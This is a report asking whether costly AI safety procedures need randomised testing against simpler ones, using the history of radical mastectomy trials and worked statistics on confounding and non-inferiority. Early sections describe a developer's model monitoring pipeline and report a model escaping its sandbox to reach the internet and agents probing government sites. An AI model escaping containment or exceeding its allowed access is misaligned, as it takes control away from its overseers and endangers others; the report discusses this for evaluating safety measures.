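# Do costly AI safety procedures need randomised comparison with simpler alternatives? The lesson of the radical mastectomy trials

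## What is being asked, and what do AI safety procedures cost?

AI safety procedures are the measures developers use to keep their AI systems from doing harm, whether through a user's misuse or the system's own unintended behaviour. They include software that screens conversations, teams of testers, and a company's decision to stop training a model. Some require almost no resources. Others take a noticeable share of a company's computing power, staff or time, and during 2026 both OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, committed resources on that scale. In this report, a safety procedure is costly if it takes substantial money, computing power or time, or makes the system substantially less useful. Its simpler alternative is a less costly or less extensive measure against the same harm, rather than no measure at all.

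The standard way to find out whether a drastic medical treatment is justified is a randomised comparison, in which chance decides who receives which treatment. For about eighty years surgeons treated breast cancer with the radical mastectomy, a disabling operation that removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes of the armpit. Researchers running randomised trials then found no survival gain over smaller operations, though many surgeons had changed their practice before the decisive comparisons were published. The question here is whether costly AI safety procedures should face the same test. The analogy needs checking at each step, because the harms these procedures target are rare and hard to observe, and a lesson from surgery may not apply to software and companies at all.

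### Costs in compute, people and time

Some procedures change the model or the filters around it. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a safeguard classifier, a separate model or detector that screens an AI system's conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during the company's own research. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning, using more computing power at each stage. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model rather than train it) that the system monitors.

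OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it now monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. If the system covered a quarter of all inference, the 20% overhead would amount to 5% across all inference. The 20% is also measured relative to no monitoring. OpenAI already monitored the work it considered riskiest, and in August it extended coverage to all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for models above a certain capability. The natural simpler alternative is the older, narrower coverage, so a comparison needs the difference in compute between the two, which can't be worked out from OpenAI's single figure.

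Other procedures are work done by people: red-teaming (trying to make a system fail), review of what a model has done, and audit by outsiders. These take up skilled workers' time. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety in November. Both figures are rough measures because they count people rather than hours and cover all security and safety work, of which red-teaming and audit are only a part. Much of what the company gives up is presumably the products those engineers would otherwise be building.

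Other safety procedures are decisions by whole organisations, such as pausing development or releasing a model in stages, to a few users first. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. One of its models had broken out of its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI systems, and reached the internet (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* reports that the pause covered training, evaluations and any running of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI later said that the pause had done real harm to its competitive position, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). It will probably face such setbacks again, since it also said that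 it expected to "hit pause" again as other issues emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

How much an eleven-day pause sets a company back depends on how close its competitors are. Anthropic has delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

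Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore notes that Amodei had previously called for 60 days. The two waits are an unusually clear example of a more burdensome procedure and a simpler alternative, and the question is whether the extra 46 days would prevent any harm.

A single procedure can incur all of these costs. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which can be a training run. Counting only the computing bill would therefore leave out the staff time and the delay.

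### What random assignment does

Suppose a developer runs 2,000 projects in which AI agents, models that act on their own through tools, write and run software. The developer wants to know how a costly procedure, human review of every session, compares with a simpler alternative, an automatic filter. Half of the projects are high-risk because their agents can reach the internet. Within a year, 10% of the high-risk projects and 2% of the low-risk ones have a security incident. Suppose these rates are the same under review and filter, but the developer doesn't know this.

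If managers decide which projects get reviewers, they will sensibly choose the riskier ones. The upper half of the table shows the results when they do this and 800 of the 1,000 reviewed projects are high-risk. The lower half shows the results of random assignment.

| Who assigns | Procedure | High-risk projects | Low-risk projects | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Human review | 800 | 200 | 84 | 8.4% |
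| Managers | Filter | 200 | 800 | 36 | 3.6% |
| Chance | Human review | 500 | 500 | 60 | 6.0% |
| Chance | Filter | 500 | 500 | 60 | 6.0% |

Under the managers' assignment, review seems to more than double the incident rate, although it has no effect. This is an example of confounding, in which the compared groups differ in something other than the measure being tested, and that difference affects the outcome. Confounding can just as easily make review look effective. If cautious teams with mostly low-risk projects volunteer for review, the two rates are swapped, and the developer wrongly concludes that reviewers prevent more than half of all incidents.

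An analyst could correct the bias in this example by comparing high-risk projects only with other high-risk projects, because the developer has a record of which agents can reach the internet. This would not correct for unrecorded differences, such as how careless a team is. Comparing this year's reviewed projects with last year's unreviewed ones (a historical control) adds further differences, because the models, users and attackers have all changed since then.

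Random assignment tends to balance all such differences approximately, recorded or not, so the analyst doesn't need to list them. A real draw would rarely put exactly 500 high-risk projects in each group, but in 95% of draws the review group would get between about 478 and 522. The analyst can calculate how far chance alone is likely to shift the result, but can't do the same for managers' preferences.

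### Better than nothing, better than the filter, or close enough

In a second version of the example, where the procedures do differ, 15% of projects would have an incident with no safeguard, 6% with the filter and 5% with human review.

Compared with doing nothing, review prevents ten incidents per hundred projects and the filter prevents nine. A developer who tests review only against doing nothing will measure a large benefit, but won't learn whether preventing one more incident per hundred projects than the filter makes the reviewers worth hiring.

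Is review better than the filter? This is a question of superiority, and the true answer is yes, by one percentage point.

The filter is non-inferior if it is not unacceptably worse than review, which depends on how much extra harm the developer will accept in return for the saving. A superiority trial puts the burden of proof on the costly procedure, which must be shown to be better, whereas a non-inferiority trial puts it on the simpler one, which must be shown to be not much worse. If a trial is too small to settle either question, people will keep whichever procedure they treat as the default, so it matters a good deal who chooses the default.

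### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Any one trial gives an estimate that chance has pushed up or down. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, in groups of $n$ projects each, the usual approximation is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

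Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when this interval does not include zero. The next table applies the formula to three trials of different sizes. In each trial, 6% of the projects with the filter and 5% of those with review had an incident.

| Projects per group | Incidents, filter | Incidents, review | Advantage of review, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
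|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | −5.3 to 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

The two smaller trials both find no significant difference, but neither result is evidence that the procedures are equal. The interval from the trial with 1,000 projects per group runs from review being slightly harmful to review preventing about half of the incidents that occur under the filter. The smallest trial rules out almost nothing, and the formula is crude with so few incidents. A trial of that size would miss a real one-point advantage more than nine times in ten, so a developer who wanted to drop the reviewers could almost guarantee a finding of no significant difference by running a small enough trial.

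Medical trials often follow patients for years, so the timing of deaths matters as well as their number. The hazard is the rate at which an event happens at a given moment among those who have not yet had it. The hazard ratio is the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in the other. A ratio of 0.8 means that the first group's rate is 20% lower at any moment, and a ratio of 1 means there is no difference. Analysts usually assume that the ratio stays constant over time, which may not be true.

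A hazard ratio of 0.8 reduces total deaths by less than 20%. If 60% of the comparison group are alive after ten years, survival in the other group is $0.60^{0.8}$, or about 66%. Deaths therefore fall from 40% to about 34%, a reduction of roughly a sixth. Now suppose the hazard under a simpler treatment, divided by the hazard under the costly one, is 1.12, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.40. The difference is not significant, but the simpler treatment could still be raising the death rate by 40%.

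To show that a simpler measure is good enough, researchers therefore need a non-inferiority margin as well as a confidence interval. The margin is the largest acceptable loss of benefit, fixed in advance. The measure passes if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. Suppose the developer will tolerate two extra incidents per hundred projects. The filter fails in the trials with 100 and 1,000 projects per group, because the intervals include losses of up to 7.3 and 3.0 points. With 10,000 per group it passes, because the interval extends only to a loss of about 1.6 points. That interval also excludes zero, so review is superior at preventing incidents, but the filter is still close enough by the developer's own standard.

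The result then depends on the margin. Someone who chooses it after seeing the data can make nearly any measure pass. If it is set at ten points, the whole benefit of review over no safeguard, a filter that does nothing would pass. Losses can also add up across trials. If the developer replaces review with the filter, then the filter with something cheaper, and accepts a loss of up to two points from the previous procedure each time, five replacements could use up all ten points. Careless reviewing also distorts the result, because if the reviewers skim half of the sessions, the two groups will look more alike than they should. This hides a real benefit in a superiority trial, but in a non-inferiority trial it helps an inadequate filter pass.

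A sensible margin also depends on knowing what the costly procedure achieves compared with no safeguard. In the example, the figures were given as 15% against 5%, but a real developer can hardly leave a dangerous model unguarded to measure them.

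## Why was the radical mastectomy standard for about eighty years without a controlled test?

Surgeons in the 1890s had a better baseline than most AI developers do, because they had seen what happened when breast cancer went untreated. The tumour usually broke through the skin and invaded the chest wall. *Prognosis in Carcinoma of the Breast* later reported survival without treatment of about 20% after five years and 4% after ten. But surgeons had no fair comparison between a large operation and a smaller one until the 1950s.

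### The operation and the theory behind it

William Halsted, a surgeon at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, devised the radical mastectomy. He cut everything out in a single piece, along with a wide area of skin. At first he took only the larger of the two chest muscles, but a few years later he began removing the smaller one too. The wound was too large to close, so he covered it with skin from the patient's thigh.

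Halsted believed that breast cancer spread outward in an orderly way, through neighbouring tissue and along the lymphatic vessels to the lymph nodes, and reached the rest of the body only later. If he was right, a surgeon could cure the patient by cutting beyond the furthest point of the cancer, but would leave some of it behind by cutting too close. German surgeons had developed much of this theory before him. Willy Meyer of New York published a similar operation in the same year as Halsted and called removing the muscle "the duty of the surgeon" (Androutsos, 2005, *William Halsted (1852-1922)*).

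The rival theory, which gained support after the mid-twentieth century, is that cancer cells often enter the bloodstream before anyone can detect a lump. If so, a larger operation on the chest does not remove cells that have already reached the liver or bones.

The operation left many women with a swollen arm, a stiff shoulder and a hollowed chest. Halsted's accounts of these effects are a surgeon's reports of what his own patients told him. *The Results of Operations for the Cure of Cancer of the Breast* (Halsted, 1894) acknowledges that some patients could not raise their arms far enough to dress their hair. Halsted considered this trivial next to death, and added that his patients were on average 55 and no longer very active members of society. *Developments in the Skin-Grafting Operation for Cancer of the Breast* (Halsted, 1913) reports that in most patients a band of skin had pulled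 tight when they raised the arm towards the head, but that none had minded enough to accept another operation to release it. By then he had changed his incisions to remedy such defects.

### Fifty patients and their historical controls

The 1894 paper covers fifty women Halsted operated on between June 1889 and January 1894. Three of them, or 6%, had a local recurrence, meaning the cancer came back in the area of the operation. Eight more had a recurrence nearby. Halsted compared these results with those of leading European surgeons. *Remarks on the Operative Treatment of Cancer of the Breast* (Matas, 1898) lists their local recurrence rates, which ran from 59% for Richard von Volkmann to 85% for Theodor Billroth.

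The European patients were historical controls. Other surgeons had treated them in other hospitals, mostly in earlier years, and nobody knows how their tumours compared with those in Baltimore. Halsted also presented his paper only three months after the last of the fifty operations, so some of his patients had had little time to relapse. His local recurrence rate also depends on the definition used, rising from 6% to 22% if the eight nearby recurrences count as local.

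Even 22% is far below 59%, so the larger operation probably did reduce local recurrence, but the size of the reduction is less certain. Matas, a surgeon in New Orleans, collected results from other surgeons who had adopted similar operations. Their recurrence rates ranged from 5% to 18%, while a pooled series from four surgeons had a rate of 30%. Matas's own rate had fallen only from 40% to 33%, and many of his recent patients had not yet reached three years after surgery.

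The survival figures were much less impressive. *Breast Cancer Surgery* (Sakorafas, 2001) reports that 38% to 42% of Halsted's patients were alive after three years, compared with 9% to 39% in earlier series, so the best earlier result roughly matched the lower of his. Only 12% of his patients were alive after ten years. That is better than the 4% recorded without treatment, but it doesn't show that removing the chest muscles was necessary.

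The operation looked good when judged by local recurrence because removing more tissue from the chest leaves less for cancer to return to, under either theory of how the disease spreads. But women mostly died of cancer elsewhere in the body. In 1898 Matas wrote that in very advanced cases the new operation would greatly reduce local recurrence, but the patients would die "just as quickly" as after a superficial one.

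Matas's own results pointed the same way. Of the patients he had treated with his older, smaller operation, 41% had survived at least three years. Of those he had treated since 1894 with Halsted's or Meyer's operation, 38% were still well, and none had yet reached three years. He attributed this to chance in small groups and to having taken on more advanced cases, and he kept using the new operation. He may have been right about the cases, but the mix of patients could also explain a series with good results.

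Halsted's next large report, in 1907, showed how much results depended on the mix of patients. It described 210 patients who had all had much the same operation. Androutsos reports that three-year survival was 85% among patients whose armpit nodes were free of cancer, 31% among those whose armpit nodes were not, and 10% among those whose cancer had also reached the nodes above the collarbone.

The mix of patients was also changing. Sherwin Nuland (2001), reviewing Barron Lerner's history *The Breast Cancer Wars* in The New York Review of Books, describes how the hope of a cure encouraged women who might once have hidden a lump to see doctors earlier. English (1908), in *The Results of Operations for Cancer of the Breast*, credited the rising cure rate to both earlier and better surgery. Sakorafas attributes the later improvement in results almost entirely to treating the disease at an earlier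 stage and selecting patients more strictly.

Old figures could also make a new operation look worse than it was. In *The Prognosis of Carcinoma of the Breast*, Patey and Dyson (1948) noted that the cure rate for women with clear armpit nodes had been 70–90% in statistics from the 1920s but was mostly 50–60% or lower in recent ones. A surgeon who introduced a new operation in the 1940s and compared its results with the 1920s figures would have concluded that it lowered the cure rate.

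### Larger operations

Surgeons who held Halsted's theory could explain any failure without giving up the theory. They could say that the surgeon had cut too little if cancer returned near the scar, or had operated too late if the patient died of distant disease. The remedy for cutting too little was a larger operation. Matas pointed out that cancer could travel from the breast to nodes deep inside the chest, so a surgeon who followed this principle consistently would have to remove nodes that no one could reach, and some of the veins as well.

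Several surgeons partly tested whether removing more tissue helped. Halsted removed the nodes above the collarbone in most patients for a time, but stopped when it did not improve long-term survival. Sampson Handley, at the Middlesex Hospital in London, devised an operation to remove the nodes behind the breastbone. It did not reduce mortality either, and surgeons soon dropped it, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Surgery for Breast Cancer* (1981).

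The idea returned after the Second World War. At Memorial Hospital in New York, Jerome Urban removed ribs and split the breastbone to reach the same nodes. In Copenhagen, Erling Dahl-Iversen and his colleagues removed the nodes above the collarbone in 98 women and found microscopic cancer in 17 that no one had been able to feel beforehand. For a follower of Halsted, this meant that the standard operation would have left cancer behind in those 17 women. One would also expect this result if the disease had already spread through the body.

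Dahl-Iversen abandoned the extended operation in 1957 because his results were no better than the standard one's. A larger study by Caceres, also without random assignment, followed patients for ten years and found that 44% of 113 were alive after a radical mastectomy and 42% of 129 after an extended one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points lower survival with the extended operation to 10 points higher. But Urban reported fewer local recurrences and longer survival with the extended operation, and his hospital still recommended it for some tumours around 1980, when most surgeons had given it up.

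So surgeons rejected the extended operation on evidence no stronger than the evidence for Halsted's radical mastectomy. Halsted's operation was the default, so the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted to change it. Surgeons who wanted to remove more tissue had to show a benefit, which Dahl-Iversen could not do, and those who wanted to remove less had to show that it was safe.

### The dissenters

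Some surgeons objected from the beginning. At a London debate that *Progress in Surgery* reported in May 1898, Howard Marsh said he left the chest muscle in place because he knew of no case in which cancer had returned there. He added that several patients had died of shock after the muscle was removed. *The Treatment of Mammary Cancer*, an article from the previous month, expressed doubt that three years without recurrence was a cure.

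Among the later dissenters, Geoffrey Keynes in London used radium implants and simple operations. Colleagues who reviewed his patients in 1953 found that they had done as well as patients who had radical mastectomies. From 1948, Robert McWhirter in Edinburgh reported similar survival after total mastectomy followed by radiation. Neither man assigned patients to treatments at random. McWhirter also replaced part of the surgery with radiation, so his results are weak evidence about total mastectomy alone.

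David Patey of the Middlesex Hospital developed the modified radical mastectomy, which leaves the large chest muscle in place, and made it his routine operation late in 1936. He followed up his patients for decades and reported the results in *A review of 146 cases of carcinoma of the breast* (Patey, 1967). He counted the result as good in 15 of 40 women after the standard operation (37.5%) and 18 of 54 after the modified one (33.3%), and concluded that the two were about equal. But he had done nearly all the standard operations before the change and most of the modified ones after it. He also put the standard error of the difference at 4.4 percentage points. The usual formula gives about 10, with a 95% interval from a 15-point advantage for the modified operation to a 24-point advantage for the standard one.

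George Crile of the Cleveland Clinic came closest to a planned comparison. From January 1955 he performed mainly total mastectomies while his colleagues continued to perform radical ones. In *Treatment of cancer of the breast* (1971), he compared 116 women who had total mastectomies with 60 who had radical or modified radical ones. The two groups had tumours of similar size, and none of the women seemed to have cancer in their nodes. After five years, 85% of the women who had total mastectomies were alive, compared with 70% of the others. The difference was statistically significant, but Crile wrote that it could not prove the smaller operation superior because he had not randomised the patients.

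His comparison had a further weakness. For the women who kept their nodes, he counted the nodes as clear only if no cancer could be felt in them for at least five years. He therefore excluded any woman whose nodes later proved cancerous, which may have removed some of those most likely to die.

### Seventy per cent against thirty-nine

Defenders of radical mastectomy had their own comparison. Cushman Haagensen, the best-known breast surgeon of his day, and his colleague Miller reported that 70.2% of patients were alive ten years after a radical mastectomy, compared with 39% after a total mastectomy. All the patients had stage A tumours, the earliest stage in Columbia University's classification. If the operation had caused the whole difference, about 31 more patients in every hundred would have died within ten years if given the smaller one.

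However, the two groups had little in common beyond the label. As *Surgery for Breast Cancer* explains, the radical patients came from Haagensen's own series in New York. A surgeon named Kennedy had treated the others in Detroit much earlier, when tumours were much larger. Haagensen was also known for selecting his patients strictly, and turned some away from surgery because of biopsy results.

Patey's figures show roughly how much such differences can shift a result. Among the patients he could classify, 64% of those with clear nodes had a good long-term outcome, against 16% of those with cancer in the nodes. According to Crile, surgeons examining an armpit by hand missed cancer in about 30% of cases, so two groups recorded as the same stage could differ a good deal. If 20% of the New York patients and 50% of the Detroit patients had cancer in their nodes, then at Patey's rates 54% of the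 first group and 40% of the second would do well, whichever operation they had. That 14-point difference is nearly half of the 31-point gap, before allowing for tumour size or quality of care.

Two other comparisons gave much smaller differences. Harnett's *A Statistical Report on 2529 Cases of Cancer of the Breast* found five-year survival of 44.4% after radical mastectomy and 39.1% after local mastectomy. More than half of the local group were in the two oldest age bands, compared with about a sixth of the radical group, so more of the local group would have died of other causes. Wise, Mason and Ackerman found no significant difference in survival at a London hospital between radical mastectomy and removal of the tumour alone followed by radiation.

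| Comparison | Outcome | Larger operation | Smaller operation | Advantage of larger, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haagensen and Miller | Alive at 10 years | 70.2% | 39% | 31 |
| Wise, Mason and Ackerman, stage II | Alive at 10 years | 59% | 53% | 6 |
| Harnett | Alive at 5 years | 44.4% | 39.1% | 5 |
| Patey | Good long-term result | 37.5% | 33.3% | 4 |
| Wise, Mason and Ackerman, stage I | Alive at 10 years | 69% | 68% | 1 |
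| Crile | Alive at 5 years | 70% | 85% | −15 |

The operations and the length of follow-up differ between rows, so the figures can't be averaged. But the best result for each side came from a surgeon who already preferred that operation, and a reader in 1971 could have found support in this literature for almost any view.

### Why it lasted

Halsted's authority is the usual explanation. He trained 17 chief residents, 11 of whom set up training programmes on his model, which produced another 166 surgeons, by Nuland's count. The operation also helped distinguish trained surgeons from the general practitioners who did most American surgery, and it was one of the few procedures that marked out candidates for the American College of Surgeons, founded in 1913. Crile recalled that in some American hospitals a surgeon who performed a total rather than a radical mastectomy had to justify it or risk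 losing the right to operate. Nuland, a surgeon himself, admitted that he had at first taken Crile for an ageing fool.

Halsted's authority does less to explain why the operation remained standard outside the United States. Patey recalled that only a small minority of surgeons in Britain questioned radical mastectomy in the 1930s, although presumably few British surgeons owed their careers to Halsted or Johns Hopkins.

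Surgeons everywhere could see the operation's effect on the chest. Before Halsted, many women died with an open, foul-smelling tumour there, and after his operation few did. This was a real benefit, even if the women lived no longer. An anonymous *Book Review* of Halsted's later results describes being "appalled" at how much he removed, but persuaded by a count of only 13 local recurrences in 133 patients. The deaths that the operation failed to prevent came later, from disease elsewhere in the body, and no surgeon could see how long the same woman would have lived after a smaller operation.

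Surgeons were also afraid of doing too little. If cancer came back in the scar after a small operation, the surgeon seemed to be at fault, but if a patient died after a radical mastectomy, the disease seemed to be the cause. Halsted wrote in 1913 that it was better to remove too much skin than too little, because removing too little was fatal to the patient's chances. The fear had some basis. *Treatment of early breast cancer* (1972) reported a randomised trial in which women with apparent cancer in their armpit nodes survived less well after removal of the tumour alone than after radical mastectomy, with radiation in both groups.

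For more than half of the eighty years, surgeons also had no accepted way to settle whether the radical operation was better than simpler ones. Randomised trials became established in medicine only after 1948, when Britain's Medical Research Council published its trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. A randomised comparison of extended radical and total mastectomy began in Copenhagen three years later. The lack of an accepted method explains the delay before 1950, but not the quarter-century of argument that followed.

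Surgeons did look at evidence, so the popular story that they simply refused to is too harsh. Halsted published results in 1894, 1898 and 1907. Matas printed figures unfavourable to the operation he preferred, and both Halsted and Dahl-Iversen gave up extensions that did not help. Biggar (2018) comes close to the popular story in *Evidence versus practice*, where he writes that Halsted reviewed his own results only once and that his successors followed him faithfully until a trial proved them wrong.

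A fairer criticism is that many surgeons resisted a proper comparison. Testing Treatments' *More is not necessarily better* describes "huge resistance" to comparing radical mastectomy with removal of the tumour alone, because doctors believed firmly in one or the other and patients demanded the treatment they trusted. Some surgeons, like Haagensen, never changed their minds. In 1986 he was still writing that a woman who refused radical mastectomy was risking her life. But belief in the simpler operations could end a comparison too. Crile's experiment in Cleveland lasted only three years because his colleagues lost faith in the radical operation. By 1958 they were mostly performing the simpler ones themselves, which left him with no one to compare his patients with.

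## What did the randomised trials find, and did they change practice?

Most American surgeons replaced the radical mastectomy with the modified radical mastectomy, and the switch was well under way before the two randomised trials that included the modified operation published their results. Bernard Fisher, a surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh, began another randomised trial in 1971, but it did not include the modified operation. HealthDay's *Mastectomies* nevertheless repeats the common view that Fisher's trial did away with most radical breast surgery.

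### Eight trials

The table lists eight trials that randomly assigned women to a radical mastectomy (in Copenhagen, an extended one) or a smaller operation. "Clear" and "involved" describe how the armpit nodes felt to the surgeon before the operation.

| Trial, years of entry | Larger operation | Smaller operation | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 1951–57 | Extended radical | Total, with radiation | 666 | Similar survival at 5 and 10 years |
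| Cambridge, from 1958 | Radical, with radiation | Total, with radiation | 204 | Survival 49.2% v 46.4%, not significant |
| Guy's Hospital, London, 1961–71 | Radical, with radiation | Wide removal of the tumour, with radiation | 370 | Involved nodes: worse survival after the smaller operation. Clear nodes: similar survival |
| Manchester, 1969–75 | Radical | Modified radical | 534 | No significant difference |
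| Manchester regional, 1970–75 | Radical | Total, with radiation | 308 | No significant difference in survival |
| NSABP B-04 (Fisher), 1971–74, clear nodes | Radical | Total, with or without radiation | 1,079 | Hazard ratios for death 1.08 (with radiation) and 1.03 (without) |
| NSABP B-04 (Fisher), 1971–74, involved nodes | Radical | Total, with radiation | 586 | Hazard ratio for death 1.06 |
| Milan, 1973–80 | Radical | Removal of a quarter of the breast, with radiation | 701 | No significant difference in survival |
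| Alabama, 1975–78 | Radical | Modified radical | 311 | 10-year survival 71% v 64%, not significant |

None of these trials found a significant overall survival advantage for the larger operation, but the early ones could easily have missed one. The Copenhagen researchers left 251 of their 666 women out of the five-year results, according to *Surgery for Breast Cancer*. Leaving out 38% of the patients can defeat the purpose of random assignment, because the women who remain in the two groups may no longer be alike. The Cambridge trial was small, so its 95% confidence interval was wide, running from roughly 11 points in favour of the total mastectomy to 17 points in favour of the radical.

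*Surgery for Breast Cancer* also describes Arthur Porritt's series, published in 1963, as randomised. Five years after surgery, 65% of women who had only the tumour removed were alive, compared with 50% of those who had a radical mastectomy. Both groups also had radiation. But the groups had 107 and 156 women, and random allocation with equal odds would produce a split that uneven only about three times in a thousand. Unless Porritt intended unequal groups, someone was probably choosing who had which operation, so the table omits his series.

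Two of the later trials enrolled different kinds of patients. Lythgoe and Palmer's *Manchester regional breast study* describes patients whose disease had reached stage II, while *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized study comparing breast-conserving surgery with radical mastectomy* (2002) describes a Milan trial that accepted only women with tumours of 2 cm or less. A woman with a small tumour risks less by having a smaller operation, so the Milan result doesn't automatically apply to the Manchester patients.

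### Radical against modified radical

Radical and modified radical mastectomy both clear the armpit, but only the radical operation removes the large chest muscle, so comparing them tests whether removing that muscle helps. Turner, Swindell and colleagues (1981) reported the Manchester trial in *Radical versus modified radical mastectomy for breast cancer* and found no significant difference in survival, local recurrence, distant spread or time free of disease. If about 70% of the women in each group survived, a trial of this size would give a confidence interval extending nearly 8 percentage points either side of the observed difference in survival.

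The Alabama trial was smaller and its result less comfortable for supporters of the modified operation. After a median of ten years, 71% of women were alive in the radical group and 64% in the modified group. Taking the 311 women as two groups of about 155, the formula for a difference between two rates gives

$$0.07 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{155} + \frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{155}} \approx 0.07 \pm 0.10$$

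The interval therefore runs from about 3 points in favour of the modified operation to about 17 points in favour of the radical. It is approximate and probably a little too narrow, because some of the women had not yet reached ten years of follow-up. A surgeon who had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 5 points could not have concluded from this trial that the modified operation was good enough. Local recurrence was also significantly less common after the radical operation.

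Women with tumours larger than 5 cm, or tumours of 2 to 5 cm with lymph nodes that felt cancerous, did significantly better with the radical operation. At ten years, 59% of them were alive after radical mastectomy, against 38% after the modified operation. The difference could be real, because a larger tumour is more likely to have reached the muscle. But if a third of the women belonged to this subgroup, its 21-point difference would account for the whole 7-point difference in the trial, and the other women would have done equally well with either operation. Dividing a small trial into several subgroups often produces a large difference in one of them by chance.

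Longer follow-up weakened the case for the radical operation. After a median of 15 years, the Alabama researchers could not show that the type of surgery affected overall survival or survival free of local recurrence (*Axillary lymph node status, but not tumor size, predicts locoregional recurrence*, 2003).

By far the largest trial of removing the chest muscle began in China in 1991, after a decade in which few American surgeons had used the operation. The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group (2005), in *Effects of radiotherapy and of differences in the extent of surgery*, collected the records of individual women from trials around the world. Four of these trials tested removing the muscle, with 4,925 women in total, most of them in the Chinese trial.

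### What Fisher's trial tested

Fisher ran his trial, usually known as B-04, through the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a network of hospitals that carried out joint studies. It went further than the trials in Manchester and Alabama because its smaller operation, total mastectomy, left the armpit nodes in place as well as the muscle.

Women with clear nodes had a radical mastectomy, a total mastectomy with radiation, or a total mastectomy alone. In the last group, surgeons removed the nodes only if cancer later appeared there. Women with involved nodes had either a radical mastectomy or a total mastectomy with radiation.

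The group without radiation allowed an unusually direct test of Halsted's theory that cancer spreads outward through the nodes. Among the women who had radical mastectomies and whose nodes had felt clear, pathologists found cancer in the nodes of about 40%. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, about 40% of those who kept their nodes must also have had cancer in them. If that cancer was going to spread to the rest of the body, these women should have done worse than those whose nodes were removed.

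Fisher, Montague and Redmond (1977) reported that, after an average of 36 months, distant disease was no more common in women whose nodes had been left in place than in the radical mastectomy group. Only 15% of the women who kept their nodes had developed obvious cancer in them and needed a second operation. Fisher and his colleagues took this as support for the view that cancer in the nodes is a sign that the disease has already spread, rather than the route by which it spreads.

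The survival results remained similar for 25 years. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) gives the hazard ratios in the next table. A ratio above 1 means a higher death rate after the smaller operation. To show the possible difference in lives, the last column applies each confidence interval to the ten-year survival reported in *Ten-year results of a randomized clinical trial comparing radical mastectomy*, about 57% for women with clear nodes and 38% for women with involved nodes. This assumes that the hazard ratio was constant over time.

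| Women | Smaller treatment | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | Ten-year survival if radical gives 57% or 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear nodes | Total, with radiation | 1.08 (0.91 to 1.28) | 49% to 60% |
| Clear nodes | Total alone | 1.03 (0.87 to 1.23) | 50% to 61% |
| Involved nodes | Total, with radiation | 1.06 (0.89 to 1.27) | 29% to 42% |

All three estimates are slightly worse for the smaller operation, though chance could easily have produced differences of this size. Fisher's group acknowledged that it could not exclude differences of a few percentage points. The figures are compatible with as many as 7 to 9 more deaths per hundred women within ten years after the smaller operation, or as many as 3 or 4 fewer. The most likely differences are much closer to zero, but B-04 did not show that the operations were equal. It also did not compare removing the nodes with never removing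 them, because 68 of the 384 women assigned to total mastectomy alone had them removed later, according to the *Contents of Lancet website material for EBCTCG local therapy comparisons* (2005).

Pooling the trials reduces the uncertainty. *Effects of radiotherapy and surgery in early breast cancer* (1995) combined ten trials, involving 4,818 women, that compared more extensive surgery with less extensive surgery. It found no significant difference in survival at ten years.

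### When the smaller operation was worse

The Guy's Hospital trial is the main exception. Women with involved nodes survived less well after the smaller operation and had more local and distant recurrence. Women with clear nodes also had more local recurrence after it, but they survived about as well as those who had a radical mastectomy.

The smaller operation left the armpit nodes in place, so treating the armpit depended on radiation. According to the trialists' list of studies, the dose to the armpit was low and cancer often returned there. The women received 30 gray (the unit of radiation dose), in larger daily amounts than in B-04, where the total was 45. The Guy's result is therefore good evidence against combining that operation with weak radiation, but poor evidence against smaller operations in general. The difference between the groups may also have faded, since *The guy's trial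 of treatments of “early” breast cancer* (Hayward, 1977) reported that by ten years they no longer differed significantly in how often the cancer had spread to distant parts of the body.

A trial that began in Cape Town in 1967 had a similar problem. Its surgeons compared radical mastectomy with a mastectomy in which they removed only the enlarged nodes. They stopped the trial after three years because cancer kept returning in the armpits of the women who had the smaller operation.

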